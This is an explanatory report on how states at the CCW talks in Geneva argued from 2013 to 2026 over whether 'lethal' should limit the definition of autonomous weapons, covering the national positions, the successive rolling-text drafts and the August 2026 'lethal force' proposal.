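# Should "lethal" be part of the definition of autonomous weapons?

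## How "lethal" entered the talks, 2013 to 2023

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but they have never agreed whether "lethal" limits which weapons are covered or is only part of the name. An agreement would cover a weapon that finds and destroys radars by itself if the word is only part of the name, but might not if lethality is a requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants rules for autonomous weapons whether or not they kill, as do campaigners for a ban and a number of states. Russia, China, the United States, South Korea and others have wanted lethality in the definition.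 In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of LAWS.

### The forum and the mandate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The main treaty provides a framework, and the restrictions are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties can add more protocols. Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said this flexible structure offered an opportunity for a protocol on LAWS.

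The parties first held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the GGE is a diplomatic body. Any party can send a delegation, and the ICRC and non-governmental organizations also take part.

The GGE has to conduct its work and adopt its reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. One party could therefore keep "lethal" in the mandate even if a large majority wanted to remove it. The rule also prevents any state from making the word an agreed threshold over another's objection. Groups working under such a rule often fail to agree. The GGE closed its 2020 work in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later in 2021 it again could not agree on how to record its discussions.

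The word "lethal" was in use from the start. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, brought a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. The word suited Heyns's job, which was to investigate unlawful killing. Kane met Heyns shortly afterwards and urged governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries backed taking it up under the CCW. On November 11 Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired that year's CCW meeting, proposed a mandate to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

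Delegations argued over the wording of the mandate. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) reports that India asked for the phrase "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the CCW" and got it. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success. The report does not list "lethal" among the disputed words or give a reason for choosing it. Campaigners did not object to the word either. Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, told the same meeting that the coalition sought a ban on "fully autonomous weapons, also known as lethal autonomous robots".

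The parties most likely took the wording from Heyns's report and had little reason to question it, because it named the topic of a four-day exploratory meeting. Simon-Michel described that meeting to Arms Control Today as "a first step toward building a common understanding" and said it was too early to predict the outcome. It is therefore hard to argue that the parties deliberately confined the subject to killing in 2013. This does not refute the narrower argument, which some delegations later made, that the parties agreed to these words and repeatedly renewed them, and that a group should keep to its mandate.

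### Definitions with and without killing

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon describe a sequence that runs without human intervention once someone switches the weapon on. Its sensors search an area, and its software compares what they detect with a stored description of a target, such as a tank's shape or a radar's signal (identification). The software then chooses one object to strike (selection), and the weapon uses force against it (engagement). A missile that guides itself to a ship an officer has chosen does not qualify, because the officer selected the target.

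The best-known version of the definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on how the American military develops and uses such weapons. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its definition was widely used in the international debate. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive but changed the definition little, shortening "human operator" to "operator". Under the 2023 glossary, an operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, while one who specifies only a model of tank has left the selection to the machine.

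In 2016 the ICRC settled on a similar idea, autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and specified that attacking includes damaging or destroying something. In its 2021 position, it referred to applying force. Other formulations were circulating by November 2017, when the GGE first met. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson 2017) records one from Norway and another from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts who favor a ban.

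| Who and when | Decisive words | Does it require lethality? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2012 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | No |
| ICRC, 2016 | "select" and "attack" targets without human intervention | No |
| Norway, 2017 | "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force" | Yes |
| ICRAC, 2017 | "select targets and apply violent force without meaningful human control" | No |
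| China, 2018 | "lethality", together with "absence of human intervention and control" | Yes |
| ICRC, 2021 | "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" | No |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | No |

The United States later wanted lethality in the Geneva text, but both versions of its own directive apply to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic" force. Kinetic force means physical impact or blast, and non-kinetic force means things like jamming. Under the directive, lethality affects only how much scrutiny a weapon needs. An autonomous weapon normally requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it reaches the troops. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt; the 2012 text gives some forms of electronic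 attack as an example. A weapon must meet all of those conditions to be exempt, so an autonomous weapon that fired something non-lethal at people would still need senior approval.

A second exemption is similar. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised systems from the senior review if they defended bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits this exemption to "materiel targets" and extends it to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. In both versions, the distinction between people and objects affects the procedure a weapon must go through, but not whether it counts as autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive, but the 2012 and 2023 versions are the relevant ones for this period.

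The ICRC's approach has the same structure, although its aims are very different. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a ban on unpredictable ones, and limits on the rest. Its definition covers all of these weapons, and it treats force against people as more serious only in the rules. So one can think that killing deserves special treatment and still leave it out of the definition.

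China's April 2018 position paper, as quoted by Lawfare, listed lethality as the first of five characteristics of LAWS. The second was autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task". The third was "impossibility for termination", so that nobody could stop the device once it had started, and the fourth was an "indiscriminate effect". *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018) summarises the fifth as a capacity to evolve by itself. If a weapon must have all five features, lethality does little to narrow the definition, because the other four would exclude nearly every weapon, lethal or not. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not switch off and that killed without distinction. By 2022 China was using much the same list to describe unacceptable autonomous weapons, as distinct from acceptable ones. Lethality then helped to define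 what states might ban rather than what they were discussing.

The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), submitted to the first GGE session, opposed negotiating a working definition. It argued that a legal definition serves a particular legal rule, and no such rule was yet in prospect. Drafting a definition to describe weapons that should be banned would be premature, it said, and would turn the talks into a negotiation over which weapons to cover. To aid discussion, the paper offered the Pentagon's definitions, which focus on people's ability to rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. "Lethal" appears in the paper's title but not in those definitions. The Russian Federation (2018) warned against any working definition that divided weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to political preference.

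### 2018: the word becomes an issue

The first organized doubts about "lethal" came in April 2018. Pytlak, who followed the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reported that since the previous November, Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had begun to see the term as unhelpful and possibly a problem. Ireland proposed removing it. Germany did not want a definition limited to lethal systems. Estonia wanted more discussion and thought lethality was a de facto feature of weapons rather than a defining one. The ICRC called it irrelevant and preferred "use of force", which existing law already uses. Pytlak wrote that the campaigners also saw no benefit in focusing only on lethal weapons, which was a large change from the language of 2013.

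Sweden doubted the word "lethal" but did not want the widest possible scope. It noted that some autonomous systems operate where they have no humanitarian impact, for instance at sea, and saw value in exploring a distinction between anti-personnel and anti-materiel weapons. That distinction would classify weapons by their intended target, whereas "lethal" might refer to the target, the design or the result. Pakistan, on the other side of the debate, would count as LAWS any system that could kill without human input.

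The group addressed the disagreement that autumn in paragraph 22(d) of the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). It noted that lethality, "as made explicit in the mandate", "does not prejudice the application of and respect for all rules" on the conduct of hostilities.

"Does not prejudice" means "leaves unchanged." The rules in question belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. They require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, avoid excessive incidental harm and take precautions. These rules apply whether or not anyone dies. For example, an attack that deliberately wrecks a town's water plant is illegal even if no one is there. Paragraph 22(d) therefore rules out the inference that a system that only injures people or damages objects is subject to looser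 rules because the talks concern lethal systems.

Paragraph 22(d) does not bring such a system into the talks. A weapon can be subject to every rule of IHL and still fall outside any new instrument the GGE drafts, just as a rifle is subject to IHL but falls outside the CCW's protocol on mines. The paragraph also supports the case for including "lethal" in the definition, since it confirms that the mandate makes lethality "explicit". Each side could accept it, which is probably why it stayed in a text that required consensus. Clause B, drafted years later, addresses the scope of the talks directly. Paragraph 22(d) also carries limited weight, because all of paragraph 22 is "without prejudice to any future understanding on characterization".

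The disagreement appears openly in an annex, a summary written under the responsibility of the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Some delegations held that lethality was an essential characteristic and that the mandate spelled it out. Others answered that the use of force triggers legal obligations "irrespective of lethality", and several added that a focus on killing would fail to address injuries and damage to protected objects. Delegations had thus set out the main arguments of the later debate by October 2018.

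Lethality was still in dispute a year later, and Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) described it as one of the most contested elements at the March 2019 session. Some delegations called it indispensable, and one replied that systems designed to be non-lethal can still kill when used. The same account mentions a discussion paper from Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg about systems that go through a targeting cycle to apply lethal force. Eleven months earlier, Ireland had asked for "lethal" to be removed, so either its view had softened or it was willing to use the mandate's term while disputing its effect.

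### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

By 2022 delegations were submitting drafts, and at first only some of the titles included "lethal". The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists a roadmap towards a protocol on "Autonomous Weapons Systems" from Argentina, the Philippines and eight others. Chile and Mexico used "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States kept the mandate's full phrase in a joint paper on principles and good practices, and China and Russia also included "Lethal" in their titles. Argentina and ten partners also submitted a complete text, titled simply *Draft Protocol VI*.

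That pattern broke in 2023. Argentina and its partners returned with a *Draft Protocol on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which omitted "lethal" from its title, as expected. But the United States and its partners, including South Korea, also dropped the word from the title of their proposal, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. The two groups now agreed on the name of the subject but remained far apart on substance. Argentina's group wanted a new binding protocol, while the American-led group based its prohibitions on what IHL already forbids.

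Titles are weak evidence. Drafters shorten them for convenience, and both texts went to a group whose mandate already contained the word "lethal", so omitting it conceded nothing. Still, the change came in the same year as the revised American directive, whose definition covers non-lethal force. Two of the governments that later pressed for lethality in the text were willing in 2023 to sponsor a proposal without the word in its title. This suggests that their position depended more on what an instrument would require of them than on a settled view of what an autonomous weapon is.

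The GGE did not have to resolve any of this while it produced only principles and reports. In November 2023, the annual meeting of the CCW's parties changed the group's task. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records the decision, which gave the group two years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". The mandate still referred to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which still had no agreed definition. But an instrument needs a scope, and once the Chair's drafts, known as the rolling text, began to circulate in 2024, delegations had to decide whether "lethal", which had been in the name of their meetings for ten years, would also limit what the text covered.

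## Arguments and a compromise clause, 2024 to June 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the GGE, introduced the first rolling text in July 2024. It kept "lethal" in the name but left it out of the description, which characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage a target" after activation without further intervention by a human operator. Readers could take the omission to mean that lethality did not matter, or assume that the name already limited the rest of the text to lethal weapons.

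The GGE argued over the word "lethal" in August 2024. *Chair's summary* (In den Bosch, 2024) records that opponents found no justification for the word in IHL, while supporters cited the mandate and wanted to keep defensive weapons out of any prohibition. The chair proposed a footnote distinguishing what a weapon can do from what it does on a given occasion. Under the footnote, any system able to cause death, injury, destruction or damage would fall within the characterization. Delegations discussed it at length without agreeing, and the November 2024 version of the characterization dropped it. Article 36 (2025), a British organization that works on weapons and civilian harm, quoted the core wording of that version, which covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

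### The March 2025 exchange

On March 3, 2025, delegations spent most of a day on the characterization, and supporters of the word "lethal" disagreed about its meaning. India proposed the narrowest test, under which a system must be designed to have a lethal effect and also have one in use, according to an automatic transcript of the morning, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2025). Singapore considered only design, defining lethal weapons as "weapons that are designed to kill", as quoted in Varella's *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025).

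Russia defined lethality by the kind of harm caused. Its delegate said in the afternoon session, transcribed in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), that lethality "as a very minimum, requires ending lives". Russia would also count injury to people, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum, but it clearly excluded damage to objects.

The ICRC still wanted to delete "lethal". If the word stayed, the ICRC wanted a paragraph defining it as able to injure or kill people, or to damage, destroy or neutralize objects. Brazil, Ireland, Chile, Canada, the Philippines and others backed this. Russia objected that the ICRC's wording amounted to removing the word, since it left no difference between LAWS and autonomous weapons in general. Russia was right, because a device that can neither hurt anyone nor damage anything is hardly a weapon, so practically every autonomous weapon is lethal under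 the ICRC's wording. Many backers of the wording wanted that result. In den Bosch replied to Russia that he had looked the word up online and that in English it could also mean causing serious damage.

The United States proposed an extra paragraph, "1 bis". Its first sentence defined lethal force as force capable of causing death. Its second kept a system within the characterization even if people could also use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects or cause injury. The American delegate found the ICRC's version too broad, because one can "neutralize" an object by electronic or cyber means, and preferred to focus on kinetic operations. Mexico, Norway, Peru, Italy and Pakistan showed interest, and the ICRC called the structure sensible. By the end of the day, in den Bosch had two competing texts and a fairly clear instruction to explain "lethal" in the text if the word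 stayed.

### The case against the word

Opponents most often argue that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. Austria, Norway and Bulgaria made this point in March 2025, and Finland added that lethality does not define any weapon system, autonomous or otherwise. Stop Killer Robots repeated the argument that September in *Box I* (2025), on behalf of the campaign coalition. Pakistan gave the example of a pellet that only grazes the skin when it hits the body but can blind someone when it hits an eye.

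This argument works against a test based on what happened in a particular attack, which is half of India's test, but less well against a test based on design or capability. The ability to kill is a property of a weapon, much like its range, and the United States noted that three CCW protocols use the word "designed" in their definitions. Austria responded that the word had opened a loophole in one of the existing protocols, because a state can claim that it built a weapon for some other purpose and leave others to prove otherwise. The Philippines shared this concern.

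Another argument is that IHL has no category of lethal weapons. Brazil warned that states would apply a future instrument unevenly because "lethal" has no legal definition and delegations are so divided over its meaning. The disagreement among India, Singapore and Russia supports Brazil's point. Austria worried that a treaty containing the word would create a category of lethal weapons, with consequences in other areas of law.

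But absence from existing law is a weak objection on its own, and many opponents of "lethal" do not apply it to their own proposals. They want the text to require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is not an established IHL principle either. According to RSIS, a Singapore research institute, they defend that phrase by arguing that the GGE should not shy away from developing the law. By that reasoning, the GGE could develop a concept of lethality too, so opponents need to show that this particular concept would do harm.

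They come closest with the argument about what IHL protects. The ICRC and Sierra Leone pointed out that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and that it also protects civilian objects. Switzerland added that many IHL rules, including rules in the CCW's protocols, cover the use of weapons against persons and objects. Austria cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which deals with a weapon that maims.

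China replied that excluding a weapon from the characterization does not leave it unregulated, because IHL and other treaties still apply. That is true, but as with paragraph 22(d) of the 2018 report, it does not bring the weapon under the measures a new instrument would add. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, would have states limit how long and over what area a LAWS operates and ensure people can deactivate it in time. These measures would not cover a system outside the characterization, although a machine that searches for power stations can malfunction just as badly as one that searches for soldiers. The same text would also have states restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects", which would be an odd restriction for a category consisting only of weapons used against people.

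### The case for the word

Supporters of keeping "lethal" rely most on the GGE's mandate. In the most careful version of this argument, the United States said that the CCW's parties had given the GGE a subject that includes the word, so the GGE had no authority to leave it out unless it agreed by consensus to recommend dropping it. Japan, France, Portugal, Italy and Ukraine also cited the mandate. Russia added that nothing had stopped the parties from choosing "autonomous weapon systems" when they set up the GGE in 2016 or renewed its task in 2023, and that both times they included "lethal".

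Ireland answered that the terminology was almost ten years old and that delegations' understanding had developed since. Austria denied that there had ever been full agreement on how the word affected the mandate. Neither argument allows the GGE to rewrite its mandate. But Russia's account of the history is weaker evidence than it seems, since a single objection would have been enough to keep the word.

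The argument also applies only to the GGE. The parties decide whether to negotiate an instrument and on what subject, and they can write a new mandate that uses a different name for the weapons. In den Bosch reminded delegations that the legal status of the rules was a matter for that next mandate. The current mandate is therefore a fair reason to keep "lethal" in the GGE's paper but a poor reason to keep it in a treaty. Even under this mandate, the United States proposed language on injury and damage to objects for the GGE's paper.

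A second argument concerns scope. South Korea recalled that the parties had created the GGE to deal with a special type of weapon, and feared that a broader text would cover weapon systems generally. Singapore wanted to prioritize the systems that pose the greatest risk to human life. Israel said that including non-lethal force could draw the talks into law enforcement, which the CCW does not cover.

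The ICRC and Switzerland replied that falling within the characterization does not make a weapon illegal. The rolling text prohibits systems that cannot comply with IHL and sets conditions for the rest. Switzerland argued that if states want different rules for anti-personnel and anti-materiel systems, they can write the difference into those rules. This is a good answer to the fear of a ban, but every system inside a wide definition would still be subject to the measures on testing, training, duration and area. South Korea was right that the scope affects the later sections.

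Still, the word "lethal" does not reliably create the exclusions that supporters describe. Police forces carry lethal weapons, so the word does not exclude law enforcement. The December 2025 text addresses this more directly with a bracketed phrase placing the whole characterization "within the scope of the application of the CCW". The word also does not obviously exclude defensive weapons, since a gun that shoots down aircraft can kill the crew. A year later the United States itself counted air defense systems and the close-in guns that protect ships among existing LAWS.

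That afternoon, Austria said that only five or six delegations had previously insisted on "lethal" and that the number had grown. It asked which weapons were causing the concern and got few specific answers. Argentina, which had led the drafts for a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2022 and 2023, was one of the states that had changed position, and it now preferred to keep the word.

The remaining argument is about who will sign. Israel warned that dropping lethality would make agreement harder still, which matters in a group that needs consensus. In August 2024, Brazil had acknowledged that the participation of all the major stakeholders was an advantage of the GGE, but said that this was not an absolute value and could not excuse endless delay, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024). How much a state should concede to keep Russia or the United States in the negotiations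 depends on whether they would accept the result. Keeping "lethal" does not guarantee that they would, since both governments also objected to other central parts of the text.

### The General Assembly

States that found the GGE too slow could also turn to the General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote, so no single government can block a text. Austria led resolutions there on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2023 and 2024. The first led to a conference in Vienna and to a 2024 report in which the UN Secretary-General repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 and encouraged states to continue discussions in the Assembly. The second, resolution 79/62, received 166 votes in favor. It urged the GGE to finish early, preferably by 2025, and set up informal consultations in New York on May 12 and 13, 2025.

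These meetings and documents mostly kept the Geneva term. The Secretary-General's report was on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the New York talks have the same name in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Secretary-General's joint appeal with the president of the ICRC is an exception. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) describes it in its *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) as a call for rules on "autonomous weapon systems".

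The Assembly's choice of words is weak evidence of states' views on "lethal". Austria put the word in its resolutions while telling the GGE that keeping it was "highly illogical". It probably used the established name to support the Geneva talks and attract as many votes as possible. The 166 votes are evidence that states want progress, but they do not show what those states think "lethal" means.

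In den Bosch also briefed a wider audience at the New York consultations on May 12, the date of his next rolling text, and called the draft his "best guess" at what a future instrument might contain, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

### How a definition became clause B

Paragraph 2 of the May 2025 text was devoted to the word "lethal". According to in den Bosch's later account, the earlier version explicitly defined the word as a capacity to cause death. Stop Killer Robots read the paragraph as confirming that "lethal" did not restrict which weapons were under discussion. RSIS described a broader definition of lethality that included injury and damage. These accounts are consistent if the paragraph followed the American model of a narrow definition followed by a safeguard.

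During the September 2025 session, delegations moved away from defining the word. In den Bosch explained the change in March 2026, as recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026). He said everyone understood that lethality includes death, so the text only needed to make clear that systems with non-lethal effects were not excluded. The December text therefore dropped the definition and kept the safeguard as clause B.

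| Version | Treatment of "lethal" |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | In the name only |
| August 2024 | Proposed footnote covering systems capable of death, injury, destruction or damage; no agreement |
| November 2024 | In the name only, with no footnote |
| May 2025 | Paragraph 2, with a definition and a safeguard for non-lethal effects |
| September 2025 | Delegations move toward keeping only the safeguard |
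| December 18, 2025 | Clause 1B, with no definition |
| 2026 draft report | The clause becomes 25B |

Clause B comes from the second sentence of the American proposal. It keeps a LAWS within the characterization even if someone can use it "in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example "to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury". The American version had mentioned only destroying objects, and the ICRC had asked on the same day for wording that also covered damage. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, notes that "loss of life" replaced "death", a change that in den Bosch attributed to the usual terminology of IHL. The clause omits the ICRC's term "neutralization", to which the United States had objected.

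The clause limiting the effect of "lethal" was part of a larger compromise. The same revision restored "identify" to the list of tasks that a system must perform by itself. Opponents of a narrow scope disliked that word even more than "lethal", so In den Bosch added clause A to limit its effect. Under clause A, a system still falls under the characterization when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Clause C allows the whole characterization to be modified later, including to exclude certain types of systems.

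### Why opponents accepted it

In March 2026, most of the states that had wanted "lethal" removed said they could accept clause B. Ireland would have preferred to leave the word out but could "live with" the clause. Panama called it a compromise and wanted no changes to it. Austria still preferred deletion and treated the clause as the minimum. Brazil and Switzerland attached conditions. Brazil said "lethal" must not exclude anti-materiel systems, and Switzerland said it would insist that the final text leave no opening to exclude relevant weapons.

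Their concession was limited, because the GGE was not writing a treaty. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots said the characterization was sufficient for the GGE's work, welcomed paragraph 2 and asked states not to narrow the text further. Once states begin to negotiate a legal instrument, it wants them to remove "lethal" and to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons in that instrument. Austria had taken much the same position in March, when it accepted an explanatory paragraph for a working characterization but did not commit itself on any binding definition.

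They also wanted to move on to negotiations. In November 2025, 42 parties signed a joint statement calling the rolling text "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the GGE's mandate (United Nations, 2025). Brazil, which had drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, presented it as support for starting negotiations. By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the text, as Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. For these governments, another year of debate over "lethal" would have been worse than keeping the word, particularly while human control was still in dispute.

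This strategy is risky because provisional wording tends to last. Negotiators would probably start from the GGE's text, and a state that then wanted to delete "lethal" would have to reopen a settled agreement and, if the negotiations took place in the CCW, would again need everyone's consent. Clause B would be the only protection left, and delegations already described its effect differently. Italy spoke of a system that is lethal by nature but used for something else, while France said that the text covered systems designed to damage objects.

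The clause had not satisfied everyone on the other side either. Venezuela asked for an explicit reference to lethality in March 2026. The United States complained that "lethal" was in the weapon's name but was not an element of the characterization. It asked to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence and keep clause B.

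## The "lethal force" proposal and its outcome, August to November 2026

The GGE opened its last session under the 2023 mandate on August 31, 2026, with about 30 hours of meeting time left. Paragraph 25 of its draft final report set out the characterization. Sari (2026), in a working paper from the University of Exeter, quotes the opening sentence as it then stood, which described weapons and "functionally integrated" components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. As in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, "lethal" was in the weapon's name but not in the description, and clause B followed. In den Bosch proposed adding only one word to the paragraph, in clause A, but several governments wanted to add more.

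### The requests on the first morning

The United States again asked to add "with lethal force" after "engage a target", according to an automatic transcript of the morning session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). India and Israel also wanted this phrase. India offered to give up clause B as well, arguing that the GGE had too little time left to elaborate on a word that had no agreed definition.

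Russia proposed a stricter phrase, "causing death to a person". Its delegate objected that the opening sentence did not specify the kind of target and so covered "inanimate infrastructure" as well as people, which Russia thought went beyond the mandate. Russia would accept clause B if the opening sentence included its phrase. That phrase seems hard to reconcile with clause B, because it would make a death part of the description and clause B does not require one.

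China wanted the text to cover only systems designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Israel and India also preferred "designed to" over "can", although India said this was not a red line. Israel argued that definitions of weapons refer to design because design reflects intended use. India distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", the phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which India said had led to disputes. In den Bosch did not want to use that protocol as a model.

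Norway gave the fullest reply. Its delegate said that "lethal" at most describes a capacity, and that under a test based on deaths, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it. Norway also called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove", since armies can use the physical effects of most weapons for different purposes. The point about deaths is a strong objection to Russia's phrase but a weaker one to the American phrase, because a rifle fires with lethal force even when the bullet misses.

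South Korea made the most developed case for the American phrase, according to the afternoon transcript, also titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). It said the earlier compromise had kept "lethal" in its plain meaning and added clause B as an exception, so writing the plain meaning into the opening sentence would leave the compromise intact. Australia said the phrase would clarify that a system must be capable of using lethal force, while clause B would still apply when someone used the system without killing. Both transcripts are unofficial, contain errors such as "little force" for "lethal force", and give the interpreters' English for delegates who spoke other languages.

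Ireland thought the addition would undermine the balance in clause B. Mexico warned that adding "lethal" or "by design" would exclude a whole range of systems.

### The chair inserts the phrase

Later that afternoon, in den Bosch showed a revised paragraph on the screen. It referred to components that "operate together to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force", and it kept clause B. He said that some delegations would not accept the paragraph without "lethal force", and that clause B addressed the concerns of the others. After a 15-minute break, he asked delegations whether they could accept the text even if they did not like it.

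Panama spoke first and asked what "lethal force" meant. Its delegate asked whether an autonomous weapon would now fall outside the characterization if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. In den Bosch answered that he needed the phrase to get consensus. When Austria objected that the term was not common in IHL, he said that criminal law uses it for force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury.

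That meaning would have helped Panama, because losing a limb is a serious injury. But the chair did not propose writing it into the text, and in March 2025 Russia had tied lethality to death. Niger thought the GGE could decide for itself whether the phrase covered serious injury. Ukraine saw no need for a definition, since IHL leaves many notions undefined and people interpret them case by case.

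More delegations objected to the phrase that afternoon than supported it. Cuba, Ireland, Switzerland, Brazil, Bangladesh, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, Senegal and Nigeria (an observer) joined Panama and Austria in opposing it or expressing reservations. New Zealand struggled to reconcile it with clause B. The United States and South Korea supported it, India called the revised text a net improvement, and France and Sweden could accept it.

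Pakistan said it had not sought the phrase but could consider it if clause B stayed and "lethal force" described "the nature of the force the system is capable of applying", whatever happened in a particular attack.

Most of the objectors said that the phrase contradicted clause B. South Korea saw no contradiction, and it was right if the phrase describes a capability. On that reading, a system that can kill is still a LAWS when it destroys an empty truck. Senegal accepted this reasoning but asked whether the GGE should exclude an autonomous system that can do serious harm just because it does not have lethal force.

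In den Bosch told Senegal that clause B included such systems too. The clause's wording does not support that answer. It concerns a LAWS that people can "also" use without loss of life, so the system must first meet the description in the opening sentence. Australia had read the text this way and was willing to accept the phrase. France also accepted it but maintained that the characterization still covered systems designed to damage or destroy objects.

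### Attempts to bridge the gap

Delegations offered several alternatives before the day ended.

| Proposed change | Who proposed it | Reason given | Reception on August 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with force" | Switzerland | Avoids limiting the text to systems that cause death | Brazil, Peru and New Zealand were favorable; the United States was open to it |
| "with physical force" | Brazil | Leaves out systems without physical effects, but does not require death | Bangladesh could accept it; the chair had doubts |
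| "with lethal consequences" or "lethal impact" | Russia | Refers to the potential to kill | The chair and Pakistan objected to describing results |
| "designed primarily to cause death to persons", after "with lethal force" | China | Leaves out weapons that might kill but have another main function | The chair advised against it |
| Restoring "can" | Russia, the United Kingdom and others | Describes what a system is able to do | Broad support; the chair adopted it |
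| Adding the 2018 report's language on lethality to clause B | India | Confirms that the usual rules of IHL still apply | India spoke last, so nobody replied that day |

The Swiss proposal came closest to a middle ground. Ireland had already said it could accept "force" but not "lethal", and the American delegate said the United States could be "open-minded" about leaving "lethal" out. This was a significant concession, because the United States had insisted that morning on lethality in the definition. The concession also fits the concern the United States had raised in March 2025 about electronic and cyber operations, because "force" might exclude some of these without requiring a capacity to kill.

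Brazil wanted to make that exclusion explicit with the word "physical". Its delegate argued that anyone who wanted to go further should explain exactly what they hoped to exclude, and Switzerland asked for the same explanation. Earlier that afternoon, China had given the example of a device whose main function is to mark targets or light up a battlefield. China did not want such a device to count as a LAWS, even though it could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the intended one, and gave the example of the 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks.

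Russia gave up "causing death to a person" and said it could work with a reference to lethal force. But it shared Panama's doubts about leaving "lethal force" undefined and preferred "lethal consequences". Its delegate explained that a system would keep its potential to kill even if a particular attack damaged only infrastructure. This was much closer to Pakistan's position than Russia's morning proposal had been. The word "consequences" was still a problem, because people learn the consequences of an attack only afterwards.

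The United Kingdom pointed out that the chair's change from "can identify" to "operate together to identify" made the revised sentence sound as though a LAWS always engaged its target with lethal force, which left no room for clause B. Restoring "can" would solve this. Russia had already asked for the word, and Ireland, Pakistan, France and the United States backed it. South Korea thought it removed the supposed contradiction altogether.

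India had offered that morning to delete clause B, but its last proposal was to strengthen the clause with paragraph 22(d) of the 2018 report. That would have addressed the fear that "lethal force" sets a different standard from IHL, but not the complaint about scope.

At the end of the day, in den Bosch said he saw two options, "with lethal force" and "with force", and invited delegates to continue the discussion over drinks.

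### The exclusion in clause A

The chair's revision also changed clause A, which now mattered more to the scope of the text than it had in December. A second sentence now excluded a system if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called this a step back but accepted it because other delegations wanted to leave out existing weapons that had caused little controversy, such as certain fire-and-forget munitions. Turkey insisted on keeping the exclusion in full.

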